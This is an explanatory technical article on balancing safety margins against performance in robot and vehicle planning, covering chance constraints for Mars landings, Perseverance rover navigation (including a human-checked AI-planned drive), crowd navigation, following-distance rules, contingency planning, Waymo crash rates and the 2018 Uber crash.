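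PPO with domain randomization and SPiDR, a method that combines domain randomization with a cost limit, both opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes. SPiDR stayed within the joint-limit budget in 84% of episodes, and PPO with domain randomization in none.

The difference comes from the training objective. Chen and colleagues trained SPiDR with the budget of 20, but the settings for the other method include no budget. The policy from that method learned to open the drawer under many conditions, and its training did not require it to spare the joints. A policy can thus be very robust at the task it is rewarded for and keep no safety margin in anything else.

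SPiDR predicts the next state in eight variations of the simulator. Where the predictions disagree, it adds a penalty to the joint-limit cost, so actions with uncertain outcomes have a higher cost. If the average cost exceeds the budget, the program gives the cost more weight relative to the reward. In this task the extra protection did not reduce the number of drawers opened, but it required more computation. Chen and colleagues gave both methods the same number of main training steps, and SPiDR computed the eight variations in addition to those.

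A high score also did not reliably indicate safety on a humanoid robot. When commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late, the robot stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes under the two highest-scoring policies.

SPiDR still exceeded the budget in 16% of the drawer episodes. Its limit applies to the average cost, which can stay within the budget while some episodes go far over it. For example, if 84 episodes had a cost of 10 and the other 16 a cost of 70, the average would be 19.6.

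## Chance constraints for spacecraft and planetary rovers

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure rather than the average cost, which SPiDR's budget limits. For the arm with the drawer, it might require that no more than 1% of episodes go over the budget. Unlike conditional value at risk (CVaR), it doesn't account for how bad a failure is, but this matters little when every failure means losing the spacecraft.

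Abraham Charnes and William Cooper proposed chance-constrained programming in 1959. It suits space missions because their managers often state requirements as probabilities. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) give the example of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*. Before each spacecraft entered the atmosphere, operators decided whether to correct its course by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold, which was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity.

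### From a probability to a distance

Suppose a rover has to pass a boulder, and its sideways position error has a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 m. To keep the probability of a collision below δ, the planner needs a clearance of

c = σ × z(δ),

where z(δ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal error exceeds with probability δ. For a 1% limit, z is 2.33 and the clearance is 1.16 m. The planner can then treat the boulder as 1.16 m wider than it is and plan as if it knew the rover's position exactly.

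If only the mean and standard deviation of the error are known, the planner can use Cantelli's inequality. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the probability that the error exceeds its mean by at least k standard deviations is at most 1/(1 + k²).

| Limit on the probability of a collision | Clearance for a normal error | Clearance for any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.16 m | 5.0 m |
| 0.1% | 1.55 m | 15.8 m |
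| One in a million | 2.38 m | 500 m |

If the error is normally distributed, doubling the clearance makes a collision about 10,000 times less likely. Without that assumption, the same reduction in risk requires a hundred times the original clearance, or 500 m on each side, which no rover could maintain while crossing a boulder field.

The larger distances can protect against errors that a normal distribution makes seem negligible. Suppose the rover's position estimate is almost exact 99% of the time, but 1% of the time its software misidentifies a rock and places the rover 5 m from its true position. The standard deviation is still about 0.5 m, and a clearance of 1.16 m fails every time the mistake occurs. To show by testing alone that such errors occur less than once in a million trials, engineers would need about three million independent trials without a failure. In practice they usually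 assume a distribution, and the clearance depends heavily on which one they choose.

Underestimating the standard deviation also weakens the protection. If σ is really 1 m, the clearance of 2.38 m gives a collision probability of about 0.9% instead of one in a million. This can easily happen on a long drive because errors accumulate. If each metre adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, σ is 0.5 m after 25 m and 1 m after 100 m, unless the rover measures its position again.

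Designers of spacecraft trajectories have often chosen their margins by rule of thumb. They may plan as if the engine were weaker than it is, according to *Robust Differential Dynamic Programming for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design* (Ozaki, Campagnola and Funase, 2017). Other researchers try to calculate the margin without assuming a normal distribution. *A Probabilistic Particle-Control Approximation of Chance-Constrained Stochastic Predictive Control* (Blackmore, Ono and colleagues, 2010) represents the uncertainty by a sample of possible futures and limits the fraction in which the plan fails. The sample can include events such as a broken component, but 1,000 futures are too few to reliably estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million failure. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to the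 same problem.

With several obstacles, the planner must also choose a side on which to pass each one, and ten obstacles with two sides each give 1,024 combinations. Blackmore, Ono and Williams (2011), in *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles*, use bounds on the collision probability to turn each combination into a problem a computer can solve efficiently. Their program then searches the combinations by branch and bound. It calculates the best result a group of combinations could give, and discards the group if it already has a better route. A faster version may miss the best route but gives a limit on how far from the best its answer could be. The method assumes normally distributed errors and a vehicle with linear dynamics, and they tested it on an aircraft.

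Chance-constrained planners usually check the constraint only at certain moments. *Chance-Constrained Control for Safe Spacecraft Autonomy* (2024) warns that a spacecraft may briefly break a limit between checks. If it moves at 5 m per second and the planner checks every ten seconds, it travels 50 m between checks.

### Dividing the risk of a journey

Mission managers usually care about the probability that anything goes wrong on the whole journey. A planner can divide this total among the steps because the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities (Boole's inequality). If a rover has a 0.5% chance of hitting each of two boulders, its total risk is at most 1%. It is 0.9975% if the two collisions are independent, and could be as low as 0.5% if the same position error causes both. The sum may therefore overstate the risk and make the plan too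 cautious, but it can't understate the risk.

The simplest way to divide the allowed risk is to give each step an equal share, but this makes the route longer than necessary when clearance adds more distance in some places than in others. Suppose each extra metre of clearance adds 10 m to the route at the first boulder, which stands in broken ground, but only 1 m at the second, which stands on an open plain. The position error is normally distributed with σ = 0.5 m at both boulders, and the risk limit for the whole journey is 1%.

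| Risk at the first boulder | Risk at the second | Clearance at the first | Clearance at the second | Distance added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.90% | 1.55 m | 1.18 m | 16.6 m |
| 0.50% | 0.50% | 1.29 m | 1.29 m | 14.2 m |
| 0.93% | 0.07% | 1.18 m | 1.60 m | 13.4 m |
| 0.99% | 0.01% | 1.17 m | 1.86 m | 13.5 m |

The best division allows most of the risk at the first boulder, where it saves the most distance. Moving a little risk between boulders in either direction would not shorten the route further. The total risk is the same as with equal shares, but the added distance is about 6% less.

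The difference can be much larger when an uneven division makes another route possible. Suppose a shortcut past the first boulder leaves 1.2 m of clearance and the only alternative is a 100 m detour. The shortcut has a collision risk of 0.82%, so equal shares of 0.5% rule it out. If the planner allocates 0.82% to the shortcut and 0.18% to the second boulder, the rover can take the shortcut and needs only about 17 cm more clearance from the second boulder, on the plain.

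In 2008, Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams published Iterative Risk Allocation, a method for finding such divisions. It starts with a division such as equal shares and finds the best route. Some steps need less than their share of the risk because the route stays well away from obstacles there. The program moves some of this unused risk to steps where the limit is forcing a longer route, then plans again. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014), by Ono, Williams and Lars Blackmore, uses risk allocation in a larger planner and tests that planner on a spacecraft rendezvous.

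### Eight more metres of driving on Mars

These methods find a planned path, while Ono and Pavone's group wanted a policy that could correct the spacecraft's course as errors appeared. Ordinary dynamic programming can find such a policy but can't include a limit on total risk. Their program therefore adds a penalty, λ, for each failure and finds the policy with the lowest total cost, including penalties. It then calculates that policy's risk, raising λ if the risk is above the limit and lowering λ if it is well below. This usually takes 10 to 30 rounds.

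They tested the program on a simulated Mars landing, using real terrain from East Margaritifer. The map was 2 km by 2 km and divided into four million squares, some too rocky or steep for landing. The spacecraft could correct its predicted landing point three times, by up to 3,000 m, then 20 m, then 6 m. After each correction, a random error moved the landing point, almost always by less than 500 m, 10 m and 2 m respectively. After landing, the rover had to drive to several scientific targets, and the program minimized the expected driving distance.

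| Limit on landing failure | Calculated risk of the chosen policy | Expected driving distance | Penalty λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.81 m | 725 m |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.82 m | 801 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | 911 m |

Lowering the limit from 1% to 0.01% adds 7.73 m (1.2%) of driving and would prevent about 98 failures in 10,000 landings. The increase is small because the map has a second good landing area, near a different target and with fewer rocks around it. Nearly all of the extra distance comes from moving there.

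The penalties show why it can be easier to set a limit on the risk of a crash than a penalty for one. With a 1% limit, the program chooses its landing point as if a crash were only as bad as 725 m of driving, a figure no mission planner would suggest. Accepting the last 0.1 percentage points of risk saves only about 70 cm of driving. A manager who saw this would probably ask for a stricter limit.

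At the 0.1% limit, the chosen policy uses less than a sixth of the permitted risk because no single landing area has a risk close to 0.1%. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016) proposes choosing between policies at random. If the spacecraft used the 1% policy about 9% of the time and the safer one otherwise, its average risk would be 0.1% and its average drive about 60 cm shorter. But if the draw selected the 1% policy, anyone who knew the result before landing would know that the risk was nearly 1%, which is nearly ten times the limit. Shortening the average drive by 60 cm doesn't justify that risk for a single landing.

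Ono and his coauthors also simulated journeys across 100 maps with randomly placed obstacles. The average planned path was 82.6 units long with a 1% limit on the risk of failure, 86.7 with 0.1% and 87.2 with 0.01%, so a hundredfold reduction in permitted risk lengthened the path by less than 6%. In 10,000 simulated journeys on one of the maps, the policy failed 8.05% of the time with a limit of 10%, 0.81% with a limit of 1% and 0.06% with a limit of 0.1%. The last figure is imprecise because it represents only about six failures.

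Allowing more travel time can also provide margin. In a simulated Moon landing with a 10% limit, a spacecraft that had to arrive within 10 days came in at an angle of 40 degrees, which spread its possible landing points over a long ellipse. With up to 100 days, it could come in more steeply, at 73 degrees, which made the ellipse smaller. The extra time, up to 90 days, shortened the expected drive by 28 m, from 676.5 m to 648.5 m.

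The landing program took about three minutes on average on an ordinary computer of the time, and a spacecraft could store the finished policy as a table. The program first calculates the lowest risk that any policy can achieve, so it can report when no policy meets the limit. These results all come from simulations that assumed normally distributed errors and a predicted landing point that was always known exactly. The failure rates in the tests confirm that the program respects its limits when its model is right. They don't show whether real landing errors are normally distributed, and the protection at the 0.01% limit depends on very rare errors.

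### How Perseverance checks a path

The rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in February 2021, checks its path with fixed conservative rules instead of a chance constraint. Its navigation software, ENav, makes a height map from pairs of camera images and considers a set of candidate paths. *MLNav* (2022) describes how ENav first ranks the paths without the computationally intensive safety check, then checks the best-ranked ones for collisions until it reaches a cut-off. The rover drives the best of the paths checked.

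The safety check, Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), comes from *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu and Ghosh, 2018). It calculates bounds on the clearance under the rover's body, its tilt and the angles of its suspension. If the worst value within these bounds breaks a safety rule, ENav treats the path as unsafe. An exact check would need repeated calculation to find how the wheels and jointed suspension settle on the ground at many points along each path, which is too slow for the rover's radiation-hardened processor.

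If the required clearance is 20 cm, for example, ACE might calculate a lower bound of 18 cm and reject a path whose true clearance is 25 cm. The rover then takes a longer route, or stops if it finds no other path. The bounds are guaranteed to be cautious only for the terrain on the map. ACE doesn't calculate a probability of failure, so nobody can directly compare its caution with a 1% or 0.1% limit on that probability.

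Even this simplified check takes up most of ENav's computing time. If the only safe path is ranked last, ENav checks all the others first. If the best path is ranked below the cut-off, the rover takes a worse one. *MLNav* and *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) use machine learning to improve the ranking. ACE still checks the paths, so a bad prediction wastes time or distance but doesn't make an unsafe path acceptable.

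Earlier rovers drove themselves much less than Perseverance. Spirit and Opportunity used autonomous navigation for about 5% of their distance, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026), and Curiosity for 6.2%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). Both articles give about 90% for Perseverance. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the rover had covered 75% of its 42.3 km while steering around obstacles by itself. The articles' higher figure probably also includes drives on which it analysed the terrain but followed a path from Earth.

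In the fully autonomous mode, Perseverance averaged 93 m per hour, compared with 82 m per hour when it followed a path from Earth without avoiding obstacles. Safety checks clearly no longer slow the rover much, though these figures don't prove that checking makes it faster, because operators may choose to direct it themselves on harder ground. *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), gives a speed of about 20 m per hour for Curiosity, which used an earlier version of the software. Spirit and Opportunity had to stop every half metre to work out their next move, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*. Perseverance can plan while its wheels are turning because it has a second processor and special hardware for images, and this extra computing power has removed most of the time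 that safety checks used to take.

Avoiding hazards still adds distance. In 2023 Perseverance crossed a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak, where a straight route would have been 520 m long. It drove 759 m, 46% more, and much of the difference came from avoiding rocks that did not appear in images from orbit. JPL reports that driving around the field would have taken weeks, while crossing it took six days of autonomous driving.

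People choose the fixed limits and sometimes change them. Verma (2026), in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, reports that the team now lets the rover tilt by up to 24 degrees and requires only 20 cm of clearance under its body. The team relaxed both limits after testing the changes in thousands of simulated drives, and now considers the old ones more cautious than necessary. By 11 October 2026, the rover had driven 45.22 km, farther than any other vehicle on another world.

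### Soft sand and blank ground

ACE checks the shape of the ground, but a smooth slope can still be too soft to climb. In autumn 2024, Perseverance started up Summerland Trail, a slope of 15 to 20 degrees on the rim of Jezero Crater. The team expected an easy climb because the ground looked like surfaces that Perseverance and Curiosity had already crossed. But the ground was much looser than those surfaces, and the wheels slipped so badly that many drives stopped early, even after the team raised the slip limit.

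The rover got through because it could stop safely. When slip exceeded the limit, it waited for people on Earth to study the problem. They noticed rocks showing through on the northern side of the hill and had the rover drive there, partly backwards and across the slope. This took days but caused no other loss. A spacecraft can't stop and wait for help during landing. Curiosity's entry, descent and landing took seven minutes, while a signal from Mars took 14 minutes to reach Earth.

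A rover can't always recover from sand. Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. At Midtoya, Perseverance's wheels slipped by more than 94% on slopes of about 20 degrees, and the scientists gave up on reaching the bedrock they wanted to study.

Another problem arose on ground with few visible features. Perseverance measures its movement by visual odometry, which follows features from one image to the next. This has worked 99.83% of the time, but one 75 m stretch with almost no visible features caused 34 failures, 42% of the mission's total up to December 2025. If failures had been spread evenly over the rover's 42.3 km, that stretch would have had about 0.14 failures.

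This matters for chance constraints because they often rely on a single failure rate. *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (2024), for example, assumes a known, constant fault rate when planning routes for a solar-powered Moon rover. A plan based on Perseverance's average rate would have seriously underestimated the risk on that stretch. Trying again would also have helped less than expected from the average, since the next image was just as plain.

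After two drives stopped there, the operators relaxed the rule. They turned off the usual response to failed odometry and required the method to work only once every 20 m. They could safely use some of the margin because they knew what it was for. The ground there was firm, and engineers knew that the rover could free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 m without moving forward. Failures continued for the first 26 m, until the rover reached ground with more features.

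Perseverance can now also reduce its position error by comparing images from its cameras with a map made from orbit, so the error doesn't keep growing on long drives. This runs on a processor more than 20 times as fast as the main one, but the processor is not protected against radiation, and tests found at least 46 faulty bits in its memory. The software therefore avoids the known faulty areas, repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 cm. During the first complete run, on 2 February 2026, one attempt failed and the next two gave the same valid position. Repeating the calculation takes more computing time, but it lets the team use a processor they could not otherwise trust.

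### Routes from a generative model

People on Earth usually choose the Perseverance rover's waypoints, the places where it takes up a new set of instructions. For drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, engineers had Claude, a generative AI model from Anthropic, choose them instead. According to NASA, the model used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous route with waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second.

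Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the engineers gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover. The model built the route from ten-metre segments, criticized its own work and revised the waypoints. It also wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover. They checked more than 500,000 variables to test whether the commands were compatible with the rover's software and to predict where the rover would go and what hazards it might meet. The engineers also reviewed the route. Images taken from the ground, which the model hadn't received, showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so they divided that part of the route into shorter segments.

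NASA's announcement describes the route as planned by AI without input from human route planners, but Anthropic reports that the planners made small changes. The one change Anthropic describes made up for information missing from the model's input. A simulation can check a route only against the terrain it contains, so it was useful for people to check the route against other images too.

The drives kept several safeguards. The rover's own navigation system steered around obstacles between waypoints, and the rover could still stop if something went wrong. None of these safeguards provided an estimate of the probability of failure, and two successful drives are far too few to provide one. Even if the true failure rate were 20% per drive, both would succeed 64% of the time.

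Anthropic, which has a stake in the result, reports that the engineers estimate the model will halve route-planning time. The checks before sending the commands take some of the remaining time. Verma wrote in October 2026 that the team was exploring generative models to propose ways of guiding the rover's navigation system along the many legs of a longer route.

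## Self-driving cars and the cost of caution

When the Perseverance rover meets doubtful ground, it can stop and wait for instructions from Earth. Around people, stopping often keeps the machine safe but inconveniences or endangers others. Pedestrians have to walk round a robot that stops on a busy pavement, and a car that stops in traffic blocks everyone behind it.

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied planners that stop too readily. In complicated enough surroundings, such a planner rates every path unsafe and the robot stays where it is, which they called the freezing robot problem. Suppose a robot 0.5 m wide has to pass between two people standing 1.5 m apart, and its planner allows for each of them drifting into the gap at 0.25 m per second. Two seconds ahead, the gap it can rely on is only 0.5 m, the width of the robot, and by three seconds there is none. In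 a crowd, the areas that people might move into grow until they overlap and block every way through.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) lists the growing zones as one cause of freezing, but adds that a robot could still freeze even if it knew everybody's exact path. If two people are going to walk past with 0.4 m between them, the robot won't fit, however accurate its forecast. A person would walk towards them and expect them to move over a little. The planner can't find that solution because it assumes that the robot's actions don't affect other people's paths.

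### A robot in a sun hat

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A wheeled robot, wearing a sun hat so that people would notice it, had to travel 6 m through the crowd. Over about three months the team completed 488 runs, some with one of four planners steering and others with a person steering by remote control. An operator stopped the robot and the run counted as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of somebody and neither of them was making progress towards avoiding a collision.

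One planner predicted each person's path separately and looked for a way through. It was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. Keeping out of people's way made the robot more dangerous. The planner assumed nobody would make room, so the robot tended to creep along the walls, where its steering was not precise enough to avoid collisions.

The cooperative planners also started from separate predictions, but then considered the paths of the robot and the people together. They gave a low probability to any combination in which two paths came too close at the same moment. In the most probable combination, everybody usually gave way a little, and the robot followed the path it had in that combination. The simpler cooperative planner was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs. The other, which also considered several possible destinations for each person, was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs. Both kept a setting for how close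 was too close, so the improvement came from a better model of people rather than from giving less weight to avoiding collisions.

The fourth planner only drove straight ahead, choosing the highest speed at which a collision was sufficiently unlikely. It was always safe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped and had to wait for the crowd to thin out. The better cooperative planner was nearly as quick as the human operators at most densities.

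Cooperation has limits. All the planners consistently failed above about 0.8 people per square metre, when people stood almost shoulder to shoulder. Trautman and colleagues also note that the nearby operator probably influenced the crowd. People can also decline to cooperate. One visitor realized that the robot was turning on the spot to look for a clear path, and kept moving to stay in front of it. *Frozone* (2020) describes a later method that steers a robot away from places where it might freeze. This reduces freezing, but the method's designers say they can't eliminate it without human cooperation.

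### Forty metres or twenty-two

A car changing lanes can freeze in the same way. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, consider a rule that a car may never make another driver adjust. The car would have to wait for a gap long enough that nobody had to slow down, and would block traffic while it waited. They also reject absolute safety as a requirement, because a car surrounded by others can't stop them from hitting it, and can only be sure of avoiding that position by staying parked.

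Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), requires a car never to cause an accident as long as other drivers stay within stated limits. For following another car, the rule gives a minimum gap of

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes ρ seconds to react, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or more. The car in front may brake at up to B.

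Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower reacts in 0.5 s, may accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time and then brakes at no less than 4 m/s², while the leader may brake at 8 m/s². The follower covers 10.25 m before braking and 55.1 m while braking. The leader stops in 25 m, so the gap has to be at least 40.4 m. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows how many cars 5 m long could use a lane if each kept exactly the minimum gap.

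| Assumption | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| Follower is sure to brake at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| Follower reacts in 0.1 s | 28.0 m | 2,180 |
| Leader may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 1,430 |
| Leader may stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

How much a robust planner's larger following gap disrupts traffic depends mostly on whether other drivers need the space. A single car that keeps a gap of 40.4 m instead of 22 m arrives 0.9 seconds later. If every driver on a full road does the same, 40% fewer cars fit on it.

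Better brakes and faster reactions let a car follow more closely with the same safety guarantee, but only if the car has them. Suppose a car keeps a 22 m gap, calculated for braking at 6 m/s², but its worn brakes provide only 4 m/s². In the worst case, it hits the stationary car ahead at about 12 m/s.

The designer also has to choose a limit for how hard the leader might brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following the rule never hits the one in front if the leader stays within that limit and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a similar proof, with each step verified by a program called a theorem prover. Neither proof covers a leader that brakes at 10 m/s² when the limit was 8 m/s². With a gap of 40.4 m, the follower could then hit it at about 6 m/s.

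That collision still requires the follower to accelerate just before the emergency and then brake at only 4 m/s². If it accelerates but then brakes at 6 m/s², it stops with 13 m to spare. Like a rectangular uncertainty set, the rule combines worst cases that may rarely occur together. The gap is therefore longer than most emergencies require, but the extra distance gives some protection if the rule's assumptions are wrong.

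Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits, because very high limits make every car drive extremely defensively and low ones leave more emergencies that the proof doesn't cover.

### One opening and several endings

A following distance keeps the same margin whether or not the car ahead brakes, but a car that will soon learn more can often do better. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews planners that compute one set of initial actions followed by several branches, such as one in which another car cuts in and one in which it doesn't. The branches must share the initial actions because the car doesn't yet know which branch it will need. The car usually computes a new contingent plan of this kind several times a second.

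Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a pedestrian crossing hidden by a parked van. It can see the crossing only from 10 m away, and can brake at up to 5 m/s² in an emergency. Ignoring reaction time, it can stop within those 10 m only if it has slowed to 10 m/s by the time the crossing comes into view.

A planner that assumes the crossing is empty keeps going at 15 m/s and, if a pedestrian is there, hits them at 11 m/s. A planner that must find one course of action that works in every case stops at the crossing each time. If the car brakes and accelerates at a comfortable 2.5 m/s², each stop delays it by 6 seconds. A contingency planner slows to 10 m/s, checks the crossing, and then either brakes hard or drives on. It loses 0.7 seconds when the crossing is empty.

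Replanning can achieve some of that saving. A car that starts braking for a full stop and changes its plan once its sensors show the crossing is empty loses 1.7 seconds. The contingency planner still does better because its plan already accounts for that later observation, so the car slows only enough to be able to either stop or drive on.

The saving depends on the car seeing in time whether anyone is on the crossing. If the plan assumes the crossing will be visible from 15 m away, the car will reach that point at up to 12.2 m/s. If the crossing comes into view only at 10 m, the car can't stop in time from that speed and would hit a pedestrian at about 7 m/s.

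### Over the crest and past the cut-in

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) tested this idea on a simulated road with a crest. The car's target speed was 15 m/s, but its view shortened from 50 m to 15 m near the top, and there might be a stationary car beyond. With a delay of 0.2 s and braking at 5 m/s², a car can stop within 15 m only if it is travelling at about 11 m/s or less.

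The planner scores each plan by how well it works if nothing appears, but keeps only plans from which the car can still stop for anything that might appear. Every 0.2 seconds it looks for a new plan that meets this condition. If it finds none, it carries out the stop it had already prepared.

Nyberg and colleagues compared three versions. Without any allowance for hidden cars, the car kept up its speed and couldn't stop in time. With a safety filter that checked each plan and could intervene, it drove normally for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not anything was there. On an empty road it then accelerated quickly until the filter intervened again. With the contingency planner, it slowed down early enough to stop for the hidden car without the filter having to intervene. The demonstration used one road and assumed that the car detects everything in its line of sight and that hidden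 vehicles stay within known limits of speed and acceleration.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report collision figures in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*. They used a scene from recorded highway traffic in which a car begins to move right, pauses, and then abruptly continues just as the self-driving car approaches. They simulated the scene 33 times with each planner, using different starting distances.

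| Planner | Collisions | Mean speed | Smallest distance to another car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the predicted path of each car | 27% | 19.9 m/s | 0.3 m |
| Two plans with a shared start, worst-case behaviour | 0% | 15.8 m/s | 6.5 m |
| Earlier planner without a separate backup plan, learned behaviour | 0% | 14.3 m/s | 5.6 m |
| Two plans with a shared start, learned behaviour | 0% | 19.3 m/s | 1.5 m |

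In the last row, the car computes a fast plan and a safe backup that begin the same way. It avoided the collisions and drove 3% slower than with the planner that considered only predicted paths. Preparing for worst-case behaviour made it 21% slower. Computing each plan took around 34 milliseconds in both cases.

Branching explains only part of the difference. The worst-case planner in the second row also had two plans, but it assumed that other drivers might accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s² at any moment. The planner in the last row initially assumed at most 0.2 m/s² and widened this range whenever a driver exceeded it. The third planner adjusted its range in the same way but had no backup plan. It was the slowest, though it also used a different solver. The last planner's high speed seems to have required both the second plan and the narrower range.

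That range is also the weak point, because a driver who has been steady for a minute and then brakes hard for the first time is outside it until the planner has observed the braking. Yang and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only for behaviour the planner has learned, and they rely on quick updates for the rest. The thirty-three runs without a collision were also variations on a single scene, and even if they were independent, they would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 9%.

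Some contingency planners don't require a safe response to every possible future. *CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that uses a generative model of traffic to produce several possible futures with the same opening, then picks the plan with the best average score. Zhong, Yao and colleagues chose the average partly to avoid excessive caution. The planner still triggers emergency braking if every opening it considers fails its safety checks.

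Robustness sometimes also saves time. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a planner built with a model that generates likely failures. The planner failed in about 11 of 130,000 simulated runs, significantly less often than a standard car-following controller, and was late less often. As with the walking robots, this suggests the standard controller had room for improvement in both respects.

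### What the crash records count

Most evidence from real roads comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
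|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The company calculated these figures itself, but the crashes come from reports that American regulators require, and other researchers can download the list. The human figure for injuries is adjusted for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without the adjustment, the difference would be about 74%. The last row is based on only about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate.

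Journal studies of shorter periods found similar reductions. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues analysed the first 7.14 million miles, up to October 2023, and found 85% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

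Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated in 2017 that it would take more than 30 million miles of driving to show that a self-driving car causes no more fatal accidents than people do, and about 30 billion to show that it is a thousand times safer. Waymo has passed the first figure but is far from the second. They also argued that the test would have to start again after each change to the planning software, so no company that regularly updates its cars could meet this standard.

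The improvement is much smaller for rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars were in 88 that caused injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected for human drivers. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the human total. Keeping a following distance protects a car from hitting the one ahead, but the car has no direct control over the driver behind. A cautious car may even brake when that driver doesn't expect it. Waymo's table doesn't separate crashes in which its car was in front from those in which it was behind, so it doesn't show how much either explanation matters.

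The totals also don't show how much of driverless cars' safety comes from caution, rather than from having sensors on all sides and no drunk or tired drivers.

Waymo's page reports no figures for delay, and the two journal studies compare crash rates, so these sources show the benefit of this kind of driving but not any delay it causes. Waymo's cars had about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. If, for illustration, caution made journeys at an average of 15 miles per hour take 10% longer, it would add about 6,700 hours per million miles. Even if caution accounted for the entire reduction in crashes, that would be roughly 2,150 extra hours of travel for each injury crash avoided.

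Other road users may also lose time. A car that stops for ten minutes in a single lane carrying 1,000 vehicles an hour delays about 170 of them, by a total of at least 14 hours. Such a stop doesn't change the crash figures unless someone runs into the car, and the same is true of the Waymo cars that stopped in San Francisco's streets during a power cut.

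## Events outside the model on the road and in DARPA's novelty tests

A contingency planner can slow down for a pedestrian behind a parked van because its designers included that pedestrian in its model. It can't prepare this way for novelty, meaning events that its model leaves out. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software did not account for people crossing outside a marked crossing.

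In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's recordings.

### 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo with Uber's sensors and software, travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a lit road. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m ahead. The software sorted every object into one of four classes (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and used the class to predict where the object would go. It normally predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane, and it treated "other" objects as stationary.

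| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | changes between vehicle and other | changes between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
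| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was crossing the road. It then had only a single position, which doesn't reveal a direction. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a history, the software assumed she was moving along the lane like the rest of the traffic.

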